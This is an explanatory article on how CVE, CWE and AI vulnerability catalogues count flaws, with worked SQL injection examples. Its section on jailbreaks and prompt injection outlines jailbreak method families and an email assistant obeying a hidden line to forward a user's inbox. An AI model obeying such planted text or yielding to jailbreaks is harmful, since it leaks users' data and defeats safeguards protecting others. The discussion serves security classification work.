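# How security registries count flaws: CVE, CWE, the AI vulnerability catalogues and the case of jailbreaks

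## Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and attack techniques

A security registry is a public list that assigns fixed names or numbers to flaws in computer systems, kinds of flaw, or methods of attack. The best known, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), has numbered individual flaws in software and hardware products since 1999. A number such as CVE-2026-21643 lets a software maker, a journalist and a scanning tool refer to the same flaw without describing it again. A companion list, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), names the kinds of mistake that cause such flaws. Newer registries cover artificial intelligence, but their compilers have not settled on a unit of counting, meaning what a single entry should be. This is hardest to settle for jailbreaks, the inputs and methods that get an AI model to do what its makers built safeguards to prevent. The number of flaws that a set of jailbreaks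 amounts to depends on the registry's unit of counting.

### Why CVE began

In the late 1990s the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that does technical work for the US government, was trying to combine the output of the security tools on its own network. These included scanners, which probe machines for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for signs of attack. Each tool had its own database of flaws and its own names for them. Martin, Christey and Baker later called this a "cacophony of naming methods" in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*.

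Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, gave an example from NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. A flaw discovered in 1991 let outsiders reach files by guessing the internal handles that identify them. One database listed it as "nfs-guess" and a commercial scanner as "NFS file handle guessing check". An advisory from CERT, which issues security warnings, covered it with other flaws under a title about patches for the SunOS operating system. Only someone who read all three descriptions could tell that they referred to the same flaw.

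Counting vulnerabilities was no easier. For NFS problems overall, the scanner had 13 probes, all citing the same 6 CERT advisories, while one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. Mann and Christey had no way to tell how many NFS vulnerabilities really existed. Christey had also faced this problem when choosing a scanner to buy. According to Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), an article for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a tool advertised as covering 400 vulnerabilities checked about as many distinct problems as one advertised as covering 200.

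The figures differed because the tools' makers had counted different things. An entry in an intrusion detection system tends to correspond to an attack signature, the pattern that an attack leaves in network traffic. A scanner's entry corresponds to a probe, and a researcher's taxonomy sorts by type of fault. Mann and Christey thought that many so-called vulnerability databases were databases of probes or signatures. Each suited its purpose, but using the word "vulnerability" for all of them caused confusion.

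Mann and Christey deliberately kept their proposed common list minimal. Each entry would have only a unique name and a description good enough to distinguish it from similar entries. Anyone who wanted to record severity or affected operating systems could do so in a separate database and link it to the shared name. A common list also requires fewer translation tables. Translating directly between every pair of *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, which is 45 for ten databases, while translating each database only to the common list takes ten. Mann and Christey accepted that this would lose some precision. They expected that entries would seldom match one to one, so they proposed to mark whether an entry in one database equalled a CVE entry, included it along with others, or only overlapped with it. For instance, the scanner's probe for guessable file handles equalled the CVE entry,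 and the CERT advisory included it.

Mann and Christey also had to choose how general an entry should be. Zoologists can say "bear", "grizzly bear" or "Kodiak bear" depending on how specific they need to be, but "vulnerability" could refer to a flaw at any level of generality. They adopted the level that existing tools already seemed to share, which was more specific than "buffer overflow" (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data), rather than deriving one from a theory of flaws. CVE's unit of counting therefore began as a convention among people who needed to compare lists, and the CVE Board, which governs the scheme, has been able to revise the rules for applying it ever since.

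The public CVE list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. By 2024, more than 400 organisations could assign CVE numbers, and they and MITRE had published 28,961 records in 2023, according to the program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). The stated benefit had hardly changed: a shared number shows that two people or two tools are referring to the same vulnerability.

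### The mistake, the flaw and the attack

Much ordinary software keeps its data in a database and sends it commands in a language called SQL. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the CWE entry for the best-known mistake in this area, includes a small program that lets a logged-in user search for items by name. The program builds its command by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks. For most names this works. But a user can type

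`name' OR 'a'='a`

and the first quotation mark in that input ends the name early. The database then reads the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition holds for every item in the table, and the user sees everyone's items instead of their own.

The weakness here is the failure to keep data apart from commands, a mistake programmers can make in any program. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The circumstances matter because the same careless pasting does no harm in a program whose input no attacker can reach.

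A vulnerability is that mistake at one place in one product. A recent example is in FortiClient EMS, a server program that companies use to manage Fortinet's security software on their machines. Help Net Security's *Critical Fortinet FortiClient EMS bug under active attack (CVE-2026-21643)* (2026) explains that one server can manage several customer sites, which it tells apart by a header in each web request. Version 7.4.4 passed that header straight into a database query, before any login check. Version 7.4.5 fixed the flaw, which is numbered CVE-2026-21643. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21643* (2026), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, classes it under CWE-89. Even for a flaw this specific, the entry is slightly unclear about which versions are affected. Its description names only 7.4.4, while its table of affected versions starts at 7.4.0.

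The attack technique is what the attacker does, in this case putting SQL into a field where the program expects data. An attacker can do this to FortiClient EMS with one web request that has a doctored header. Attackers could do it to Cisco's Secure Email Gateway by sending an email containing SQL statements, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco patches actively exploited email gateway zero-day (CVE-2026-76461)* (2026). Both attacks are SQL injection, but they exploit separate vulnerabilities in different companies' products, each with its own CVE number and fix.

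People often use the attacker's word for the weakness, the vulnerability and the attack technique alike. MITRE labels "SQL injection" an attack-oriented phrase. The official name of CWE-89 starts with the programmer's mistake, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", and adds the attacker's phrase in parentheses. The number of malicious inputs can differ from the number of vulnerabilities. MITRE's entry gives further inputs that work against the same search program, including one that deletes the whole table of items. They do different damage, but one repair to the line that builds the command stops them all, so there is one vulnerability. In 2008 attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string that worked against many different programs. Where those programs had been written separately, the string exploited many vulnerabilities.

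CVE defines a vulnerability in terms of weaknesses, which links its list to CWE. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means someone can read what they should not, change what they should not, or stop the system from working. The definition continues with "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Under the definition's opening words, every CVE entry is an instance of something that CWE ought to be able to name. Each record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability, may name more than one, and should use CWE to do so.

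A CVE entry needs a product, a weakness in it, and a way to exploit that weakness that harms security. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign the numbers, must judge whether flaws count as one vulnerability or several, mainly by asking whether someone could fix one without fixing the others.

### Five registries

Each CVE entry identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that everyone who has to find, report or repair it can use the same name. A board drawn from industry, government and research governs CVE. MITRE is the secretariat and, as of the 2024 anniversary report, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is the sponsor.

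MITRE also maintains CWE, which it started in 2005. Each entry describes a kind of weakness, at one of several levels of generality. Developers and analysts use the list to classify flaws by cause and to avoid repeating them.

The basic entry in MITRE ATLAS, from the same company, is a technique for attacking AI systems, filed under the attacker's goal. Defenders use ATLAS to plan tests and describe incidents.

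The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each entry is a broad risk, and the list is meant to help developers decide which risks to address first.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a project of the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It aims to build a public record of how AI systems go wrong, including failures such as biased output that traditional security lists would leave out. It holds both reports of particular observed failures and more general vulnerability entries.

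An SQL injection attack through a chatbot could appear in several registries at once, as a numbered flaw in CVE, an example under CWE-89 and a case of a wider risk in another catalogue, so adding up their entries would not give a meaningful total.

### Models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Describing flaws in AI products also requires distinguishing the model from the application. A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. An application is the software that loads the model, feeds it input and acts on the output. A chat website and an assistant that reads a user's email are both applications, and they may run on the same model. Some flaws in AI products have nothing to do with the model. For example, MITRE lists under CWE-89 a real case of SQL injection in an AI chatbot through a conversation message. The application pasted text into a database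 command, a flaw that any text box could have had.

A safeguard is a measure against harmful output. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and this training changes the models' weights. They may also add filters, which are separate programs that check a model's input or output.

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks put the forbidden request in a story or give the model a role to play. Others disguise the request in a code or a little-used language, or spread it over many messages that look innocent individually. Still others are odd strings of characters found by automated search. The word can mean a single text that worked once or a general method that anyone can use to produce hundreds of such texts, so two counts can differ by orders of magnitude simply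 because they use different meanings.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions the application's developer did not intend it to follow. It is named after SQL injection, which works in a similar way. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any fetched documents as one run of text, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which send the command and the data to the database separately. Training can make a model favour the developer's instructions over a stranger's, but it gives no comparable guarantee against prompt injection.

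Prompt injection and jailbreaking often coincide. A user who talks a shop's chatbot out of the shop's instructions and into writing something its safeguards forbid has done both. But if an email assistant obeys a hidden line in a message telling it to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the attack is only prompt injection, because forwarding mail is an ordinary task that the model isn't trained to refuse. Someone who runs a model on their own computer and coaxes a forbidden recipe out of it has jailbroken it without prompt injection. They are the model's rightful user and have no application developer's instructions to override, so the failure is in the model's refusal.

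The victims also differ. In the email case the user loses private data, which is a plain breach of confidentiality. In the other case the user gets exactly what they asked for and any harm falls on people outside the system, so it is hard to find the harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability that CVE's definition describes.

Like "SQL injection", both words describe what an attacker does, without identifying the weakness that made it possible or where the vulnerability lies. Suppose that testers report 400 jailbreaks of one model, a kind of result that several schemes published in 2026 try to rate. A registry could count these as 400 flaws, one flaw or none. Counting each input gives 400, but in the SQL case many inputs against one faulty line of code counted as a single vulnerability. A model has no such line to repair, and retraining may stop only some of the jailbreaks, so it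 is hard to say which of them belong together. One could trace them all to a single cause, that refusal training does not hold for every way of phrasing a request, but so many models share this cause that it looks more like a weakness than a vulnerability. The count could also be zero, because the CVE Program advises CNAs, with some exceptions, against treating a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. It also forbids them to decide solely on the ground that the technology is AI.

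## How CVE decides what is one vulnerability

CVE counts instances, so two separate flaws of the same kind normally get an entry each. An entry covers one flaw in one product, or in code that several products share. The best argument for counting this way is that people use the list to decide what to repair. Someone who runs FortiClient EMS can look up CVE-2026-21643 and see which version to replace. Learning that SQL injection is common in server software would help them much less.

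A supplier can also fix an instance completely. Once the supplier repairs the line that builds the database command, the new version no longer has the flaw, and anyone can check this by trying the old attack. No supplier can eliminate SQL injection as a kind of mistake, because programmers will keep making it.

The CVE Program requires every record to name at least one product that has or may have the flaw, and recommends that the record identify the fixed versions. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (HSSEDI) prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives an older version of the reasoning, that a flaw needs a CVE number, formally a CVE ID, only if several parties have to communicate about it. A company can fix a flaw in its own website without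 telling anyone, so such flaws did not get IDs at the time. The CVE Program has since dropped this exclusion, and flaws in services that run only on the supplier's computers can now receive IDs. The need for repair is a weaker reason to assign IDs to these flaws, since customers have nothing to install.

### From a report to a number of IDs

A CNA that receives a report first decides whether it describes a vulnerability, and the advice on bypassing imperfect defences applies at this stage. The CNA then decides how many vulnerabilities the report describes. The CVE Program's operational rules of August 2026 distinguish between what CNAs must, should and may do. Several of the counting rules, including the main one, are only recommendations.

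The main test is whether the flaws are independently fixable. CNAs should consider this when they decide whether separate vulnerabilities exist (rule 4.1.9), and should give different IDs to flaws that pass the test (4.2.11). Under MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, last updated in January 2018, the CNA asks whether someone could write a code change that repaired only the flaw in question. The supplier does not have to repair the flaws separately, so ten independently fixable flaws repaired in one update still count as ten vulnerabilities. A common sign of independence is that the flaws affect different versions of the product.

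Some flaws exist only in combination with others. An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it, so the program stores a wrong and often much smaller number. If the program then uses that number to decide how much memory to reserve, a buffer overflow can follow. If the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does, CNAs should treat the two as one vulnerability (4.1.10). CNAs must not give different IDs to two vulnerabilities that fully depend on each other (4.2.15).

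A CNA often cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable, because it may have a short report and no access to the source code. In that case, it should assign a single ID (4.2.12).

When a flaw appears in several products that share the vulnerable code, the CNA must not assign more than one ID, and all the products appear under it. If the products do not share the code, each should get its own ID, and the same applies when the CNA is uncertain whether they share it (4.2.13). Doubt therefore increases the count across products, although it reduces the count within a single product.

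The 2016 paper gives a practical reason for splitting across products. Analysts were spending time tracing which products had borrowed code from which. HSSEDI estimated that if they stopped, they would miss about six such relationships a year and cut processing time by up to 2%. It accepted that some flaws would get several IDs and that users would waste effort on problems they had already handled.

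A product can also be vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functions, or because it follows a specification, a published description of how programs should behave. The CNA then has to ask whether there was a secure way to use the function or follow the specification (4.2.14). Suppose a specification for payment messages requires every program to put the customer's password in a web address, where strangers can read it. Every program that follows the specification has the flaw, so one ID covers them all. If the specification also allowed a protected field, each program that used the web address anyway would get its own ID. HSSEDI's example was strcpy, a function in the C programming language that copies text without checking whether it fits. Programmers are supposed to check the input, so a careless use of strcpy is a flaw in the program that calls it. When the CNA does not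 know whether a secure way exists, it should again assign separate IDs.

An incomplete fix can also lead to a second ID. Suppose an attacker can read files outside a permitted folder by typing "../", which means "go up one folder", and the supplier responds by deleting every "../" from the input. The attacker can then type "....//", because deleting the "../" in the middle leaves another "../". MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005) uses these two inputs as an example and assigns two IDs, because the attacks work on different versions. The CVE Program (2014) likewise told assigners to split off a flaw that resulted from an incomplete fix. Under the present rules, the CNA may either treat what remains as a new vulnerability with a new ID or keep using an existing ID (4.2.8).

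A CNA can revise its count later. It may merge several IDs into one. It must then reject the redundant records, and should consider which ID came first and which is used most (4.5.3.8). It may also split one ID into several (4.5.3.9). Under MITRE's 2018 *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, the most commonly cited ID survived a merge. If there was no clear winner, MITRE preferred the ID used by the most authoritative source, then the one that had been public longest, and finally the one with the smallest number. In a split, the original ID stayed with the flaw most commonly associated with it. These preferences make sense if the main aim is to keep existing references working.

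### A worked example

Suppose a tester examines Shopfront 3.0, an invented program for running a web shop, and reports twelve findings that all concern SQL injection.

Six of the findings are search fields, such as name, price and colour. Whatever a customer types into any of them goes to one shared function, which pastes it into a database command. The login form and the order lookup make the same mistake, but each builds its own command in its own file. The refund form also pastes text into a command, after a filter removes quotation marks. The tester found that the filter misses quotation marks in an unusual encoding, and reported the form and the filter as two findings. The last two findings are fields in an export module whose source code neither the tester nor the CNA can see.

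Two other products have the same problem. Marketstall's developers copied Shopfront's search function, while Tradepost's developers wrote their own and made the same mistake. Six fields lead to the search function in each of these two products, which brings the total to 24 findings.

| Findings | Reason for the count | IDs added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopfront: six search fields | One repair to the shared function stops all six (4.2.11) | 1 | 1 |
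| Shopfront: login form and order lookup | Each is independently fixable (4.2.11) | 2 | 3 |
| Shopfront: refund form and filter | Neither does harm without the other (4.1.10, 4.2.15) | 1 | 4 |
| Shopfront: two export fields | The CNA is uncertain (4.2.12) | 1 | 5 |
| Marketstall: six search fields | The product shares the vulnerable code (4.2.13) | 0 | 5 |
| Tradepost: six search fields | The product does not share the code (4.2.13) | 1 | 6 |

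The 24 findings receive six CVE IDs. Most of the reduction comes from the 18 search fields, which add only two IDs. The total depends partly on what the CNA knows. If nobody could establish whether Marketstall's developers had copied the function, Marketstall would get its own ID and the total would be seven. If Shopfront's supplier later revealed that the two export fields use separate code, the CNA could split that ID, which would also make the total seven. If version 3.1 fixed the search function for words but not for prices, the CNA could assign a new ID for the remaining flaw or keep the old one, so either six or seven would be correct.

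Shopfront's developers could leave the shared function alone and add a check at each of the six search fields. Each check would stop one attack and leave the other five working, so the flaws would look independently fixable. A CNA that reasoned this way would give Shopfront ten IDs instead of five. The mistake is better located in the shared function, because the faulty command would still be there for any seventh field that someone added. The test works well when people can agree on which code is wrong, but that is a judgement, and the CVE Program explicitly leaves the interpretation of "independently fixable" to the CNA.

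### When CVE counted partly by type

Independent fixability is a fairly recent test. Christey (2013), in *CVE abstraction choices and the Linux kernel*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, recalled that MITRE had tried to give each vulnerability its own ID in CVE's first couple of years, but analysts often lacked the information to know how many vulnerabilities there were. They would settle on a number, and two weeks later new details would suggest a different one.

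MITRE therefore looked for features that analysts could usually learn early and that seldom changed. By 2005 it had settled on the type of bug and the versions affected. Two bugs in the same product got separate IDs if they were of different types or if one was present in a version that the other was not. Otherwise they shared an ID, even if they were in different programs within the product.

Under these rules, one ID could cover many separate mistakes. For example, CVE-2004-0737 covers cross-site scripting in the search module of Php-Nuke, a website builder. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant code in a web page that other people will open. The entry lists eleven parameters through which the attack worked. Several may have been separately fixable, but nobody had to check, because they were the same type of bug in the same product and so got one ID.

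MITRE also showed how much the count depended on the rule, using an imaginary program with five bugs. Version 1.0 had buffer overflows in parameters X and Y and an SQL injection in X, while version 2.0 had an SQL injection in Y and a buffer overflow in Z. Assigning one ID per report would give one ID, splitting only by type or only by version would give two, and splitting only by parameter would give three. MITRE's own rules gave four, and assigning an ID to every bug would give five. MITRE conceded that its rules did not always follow "natural" logic and claimed only that they were consistent.

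For years, therefore, CVE's unit was partly a class, made up of all the bugs of one type within one range of versions of one product. The 24 findings in the example above would have produced about two IDs. Shopfront's eleven injection points would have shared one ID, as long as they affected the same versions, and that ID would also have covered Marketstall's copied code. Tradepost would have had the other. An analyst might have treated the refund form's filter as a different type of bug and given it a third ID.

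This compromise was challenged in 2013, after a researcher reported about 20 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that could leak information from memory. An assigner gave them all a single ID, and Petr Matousek objected on the mailing list. Christey replied that different groups needed different units. Many system administrators only wanted to know which update to install, and one update might fix dozens of bugs. Open-source developers wanted an ID for every bug, to track each fix through the many versions of Linux. CVE was a compromise between these needs, which he called a "coordination ID", and it suited nobody perfectly.

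Christey's reply also exposed a problem with counting by type. "Information leak" describes the result of a bug, and several types of bug can produce it, so closer study would probably have split the group. No one yet knew which versions each bug affected, either. He suggested counting by subsystem, meaning each part of the kernel's source code, which would have given about 11 IDs. The same report could have produced 1, 11 or 20 entries, with a reasonable argument for each.

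The 2016 paper proposed to drop type from the counting decision, mainly because researchers were disclosing flaws faster than CVE could number them. HSSEDI pointed out that people define types by cause, effect or method of attack, and that the security community had not agreed on any of these. Finding the type also took extensive research. Counting by type had made sense when developers knew little about secure programming. It had seemed natural to put many buffer overflows under one ID because the developer had made a single conceptual error, failing to consider that input might be too long. By 2016 analysts understood buffer overflows in other ways, for instance as the final effect of an unrelated coding error.

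Timing also affected the count. If one person disclosed several flaws within 48 hours, CVE treated them as one disclosure. Five flaws of the same type in the same version, reported separately by the same person over a single day, would therefore get one ID.

HSSEDI suggested replacing type as the criterion with "distinct finding" or "independently fixable". It expected this to cut processing time by about 10% but leave the entries with less technical detail. "Independently fixable" became the first step in the counting rules that MITRE published by 2018, and it is still the main test in the 2026 rules. Records still carry CWE labels, but two flaws with the same label can have different IDs.

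The change brought CVE closer to counting instances. Analysts no longer have to agree on the type of bug, but they do have to know the code well enough to judge whether bugs could be fixed separately. The CVE Program does not apply rule changes retroactively, so the list contains entries made under different rules, and the Php-Nuke entry still covers eleven parameters. Any difference between the number of CVE entries in 2004 and 2026 therefore partly reflects a change in what counts as one vulnerability.

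### What the yearly totals measure

The number of entries has grown quickly. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick. CVE.ICU, a website that tracks the list, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of teams that respond to attacks, put the 2025 total at 49,972, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Forecasters expected a smaller rise. Early in 2026, FIRST's median forecast for the year was around 59,000, with the upper end of its range near 118,000. By June it had raised its forecast to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

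A CVE total measures reporting more than risk, so a doubling in a year does not mean that software became twice as dangerous. Poleg, who charts the monthly figures on his data site *Old/New*, notes that the count depends on how many people are looking for flaws, how many organisations may assign IDs, and how readily they file records.

All three have changed. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Suppliers are among them. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google repaired 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July, against 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and that Google itself had reported 401 of the 433. Many of these flaws may have been in the browser for years. If so, the update made Chrome's users safer even though the CVE total rose.

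The number of organisations that assign IDs has also grown, from just over 400 in 2024 to more than 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). A single new assigner can noticeably raise the number of records. The Linux project became a CNA in February 2024. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that the project then assigned IDs for thousands of backported bug fixes, which are repairs that developers copy into older versions still in use. Help Net Security adds that GitHub's advisory service and VulnCheck have also raised the totals by filing records for old flaws that had never had one.

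Figures for attacks show a different pattern and disagree with one another. Business Standard found no rise by late July in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Greig's *Google* (2026), an article for The Record, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Monthly disclosures doubled over those eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 exploited flaws to its broader catalogue in 2026 by mid-November, and that the exploited share of all flaws was stable at about 1.4%.

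A stable share of 1.4% is not as reassuring as it sounds, because if the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The share is also hard to interpret, because new CNAs add records without adding attacks, so it could fall while the danger stayed the same. Zero Day Clock, a public website, plots CVE records beside catalogues of exploited flaws but by design never divides one count by the other.

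The objection therefore holds for the totals. The usual reply is that CVE never claimed to measure risk. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security made this argument on 30 July 2026 at an online forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, organised by the CVE Program. According to the organiser's notes (CVE Program, 2026), he said that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that a growing catalogue does not show that managing vulnerabilities has become impossible. Ray Carney of Tenable, another security company, said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but that an organisation needs other information to decide whether to repair it first, such as whether attackers are using it and whether they could reach the organisation's own systems.

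CVE's history supports critics of its yearly totals. Mann and Christey deliberately left severity out of their 1999 proposal. Under the current rules, a CNA should assign an ID when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will be public, and the product falls within its scope. The rules set no minimum severity, so a serious flaw in a product used by millions and a minor one in a product with few users each add one to the total. The criticism therefore applies to using the totals to rank products or describe the state of security, and does little to weaken the case for numbering each flaw.

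### Duplicates

If CVE is a naming system, duplicates are a more serious problem than a large number of entries, because two IDs for one flaw bring back the confusion the list was meant to end.

Participants in the July forum described a sharp rise in duplicate reports. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a supplier of chips and software, said that organisations may find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Checks stop most of these reports from becoming CVE records, but each check takes time. Daniel Larson of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws that no other CNA covers, may have to decide with incomplete technical information while the suppliers who could help are overloaded.

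This could affect the count. A hurried CNA will more often be uncertain and fall back on the rules for uncertain cases. More flaws within a product will then share an ID, and more copies of the same code in different products will get separate IDs. The total could rise or fall, but either way the entries will correspond less closely to separate flaws.

Under the 2026 rules, CNAs should take reasonable steps to detect repeated requests for the same vulnerability, and should ask requesters whether they have already asked another CNA. The most capable AI models may find flaws faster than existing CNAs can process them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which the companies that build these models can assign IDs to flaws they discover in other organisations' products, under stricter conditions than ordinary CNAs face.

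A company in the pilot must provide reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. Before assigning an ID, the company must check for duplicate or overlapping findings and identify who is responsible for the product. If the supplier is a CNA, the company must not assign the ID. Otherwise, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose another CNA, and may assign the ID itself if no CNA has done so after 72 hours. The company should not assign an ID if an attack would work only on an installation that is unsupported or has no real importance for security. Flaws that qualify and become public should get an ID, however minor.

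These conditions address the right problem, but they bind only the companies that take part. KIberblick cites VulnCheck's count of 442 CVE records attributable to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by 9 November 2026, or about 0.5% of the year's total. Most of the other flaws found with AI came from many researchers and firms, who can send the same finding to several CNAs without checking for duplicates first.

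## How CWE sorts kinds of weakness

CVE entries are most useful to people who run or repair existing products. A programmer starting a new web shop has no known flaws to look up, but can still learn from CWE, which lists the mistakes that programmers keep making. The 24 findings in the Shopfront example came to six CVE IDs, but all six records could carry the same CWE label, CWE-89.

The best argument for counting kinds of weakness is that the same kind can remain in other products after one flaw is repaired. Once every customer has installed version 7.4.5 of FortiClient EMS, CVE-2026-21643 will mainly be of historical interest. But Fortinet's repair did nothing for users of Cisco's email gateway, where other programmers had made the same mistake. CVE lists the two flaws separately, though both come from a mistake that attackers were already exploiting on a large scale in 2008.

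Developers can also prevent a whole kind of weakness by banning the practice that causes it. To prevent SQL injection, for example, a supplier can ban pasting user input into database commands, require prepared statements, and use a tool to reject any change that breaks these rules. This prevents flaws that nobody would otherwise have found, including flaws in programs not yet written. Buyers can ask a supplier how it prevents SQL injection, but they cannot ask about an undiscovered flaw. *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes ranking weaknesses as integral to the US government's campaigns for building and buying secure technology.

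A count of kinds cannot replace a count of flaws, because a product with five kinds of flaw might have five flaws or five thousand. To count kinds, people also have to agree on what one kind is. CWE deals with this by describing weaknesses at several levels of generality.

### From pillar to variant

Suppose a web page works as a calculator by passing whatever the user types to eval, a function in several programming languages that runs text as code. If the user types "2+2", eval returns 4, but it would also run a command from an attacker that deletes the server's files.

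This mistake has a place at each of CWE's four levels:

| Level | Entry | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization | The program does not make sure that data are well formed and safe before using them or passing them on |
| Class | CWE-74, Injection | Outside input can change how another component interprets what the program sends it |
| Base | CWE-94, Code Injection | Outside input can change the code that the program builds |
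| Variant | CWE-95, Eval Injection | Outside input containing code goes into a call such as eval |

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of CWE entries published in April 2026, defines the levels. A pillar is a weakness in its most abstract form. A class is still very abstract and usually independent of any language or technology. It typically specifies one or two "dimensions" of a problem, such as the program's behaviour and the resource involved. A base entry specifies two or three dimensions, enough to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent the weakness. A variant specifies three to five and typically concerns one language or technology.

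The best level of detail depends on the purpose. More specific entries are easier to act on. A programmer can directly follow "do not pass user input to eval", while "neutralize data properly" gives almost no guidance. More general entries show what different mistakes have in common. For example, CWE-74 covers both SQL injection and passing user input to eval, because in both cases the program lets outside input change the meaning of a command.

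This makes it hard to say how many kinds of weakness there are. CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Many of these overlap, because the list includes general entries along with their special cases, and the calculator's single mistake fits four of them. CWE also has entries that are not weaknesses. These include views, which are selections for a particular audience, and groupings, which bring together weaknesses that share a characteristic. With these, the list has 1,477 entries. MITRE called groupings "categories" until version 5.0, and changed the name because people confused categories with classes.

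The April 2026 selection for AI products shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It contains 17 weaknesses: 4 classes, 12 base entries and 1 variant. Someone counting the kinds of weakness common in AI products could reasonably answer 17, or 12 if they counted only base entries. The 17 also overlap, because the selection includes both command injection (CWE-77) and a special case of it, prompt injection (CWE-1427).

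### Which entries may label a CVE record

MITRE gives each entry one of four recommendations for labelling vulnerabilities: Allowed, Allowed-with-Review, Discouraged or Prohibited. It normally allows bases and variants, and prefers bases for describing the root cause of a vulnerability. Classes often require review because a more specific entry may fit better, and MITRE discourages using pillars and many classes. It prohibits using views and groupings, which do not describe a mistake.

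A CNA labelling the calculator's flaw should therefore choose CWE-95. CWE-707 would also be accurate, but developers would learn almost nothing from it. If the CNA knew only that an attacker could run code on the server, and not how, it might only be able to justify a more general label.

An entry's level does not fully determine whether MITRE recommends using it. CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, is a base entry, but MITRE discourages its use. According to GCVE, a European vulnerability database, this is because MITRE may still revise the entry as research develops.

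A vulnerability can also have more than one label. CWE uses "chain" for a series of weaknesses in which one leads to the next. One of MITRE's examples is a software library that uses a language model to write database queries and display the results. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the library run Python code. In this vulnerability, CWE-1427 (prompt injection) leads to CWE-94 (code injection).

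### How the Top 25 combines the two lists

CVE records describe individual flaws, and the CWE labels on them identify the kinds of weakness involved. MITRE uses these labels to produce an annual ranking, the CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses. The 2025 edition, based on records from June 2024 to June 2025, was still the latest at the end of October 2026.

The ranking also uses severity scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. MITRE (2024) gives the formula in three steps:

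frequency = (records with this label − fewest for any label) ÷ (most for any label − fewest for any label)

severity = (average CVSS score for this label − lowest CVSS score) ÷ (highest CVSS score − lowest CVSS score)

danger score = frequency × severity × 100

The first two steps convert both quantities to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a weakness with thousands of records does not outweigh the severity scores. For 2024, MITRE used only records scored under CVSS 3.0 or 3.1, because other versions calculate severity differently. The 2025 edition again combined frequency with average severity, as MITRE (2026) confirms in the method for a companion list on exploited flaws.

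Suppose a very small registry records four weaknesses, and its CVSS scores range from 2 to 10. Stack-based and heap-based overflows are buffer overflows in different areas of memory.

| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 110 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Stack-based overflow | 60 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Heap-based overflow | 40 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 22.5 |
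| Password written into the code | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |

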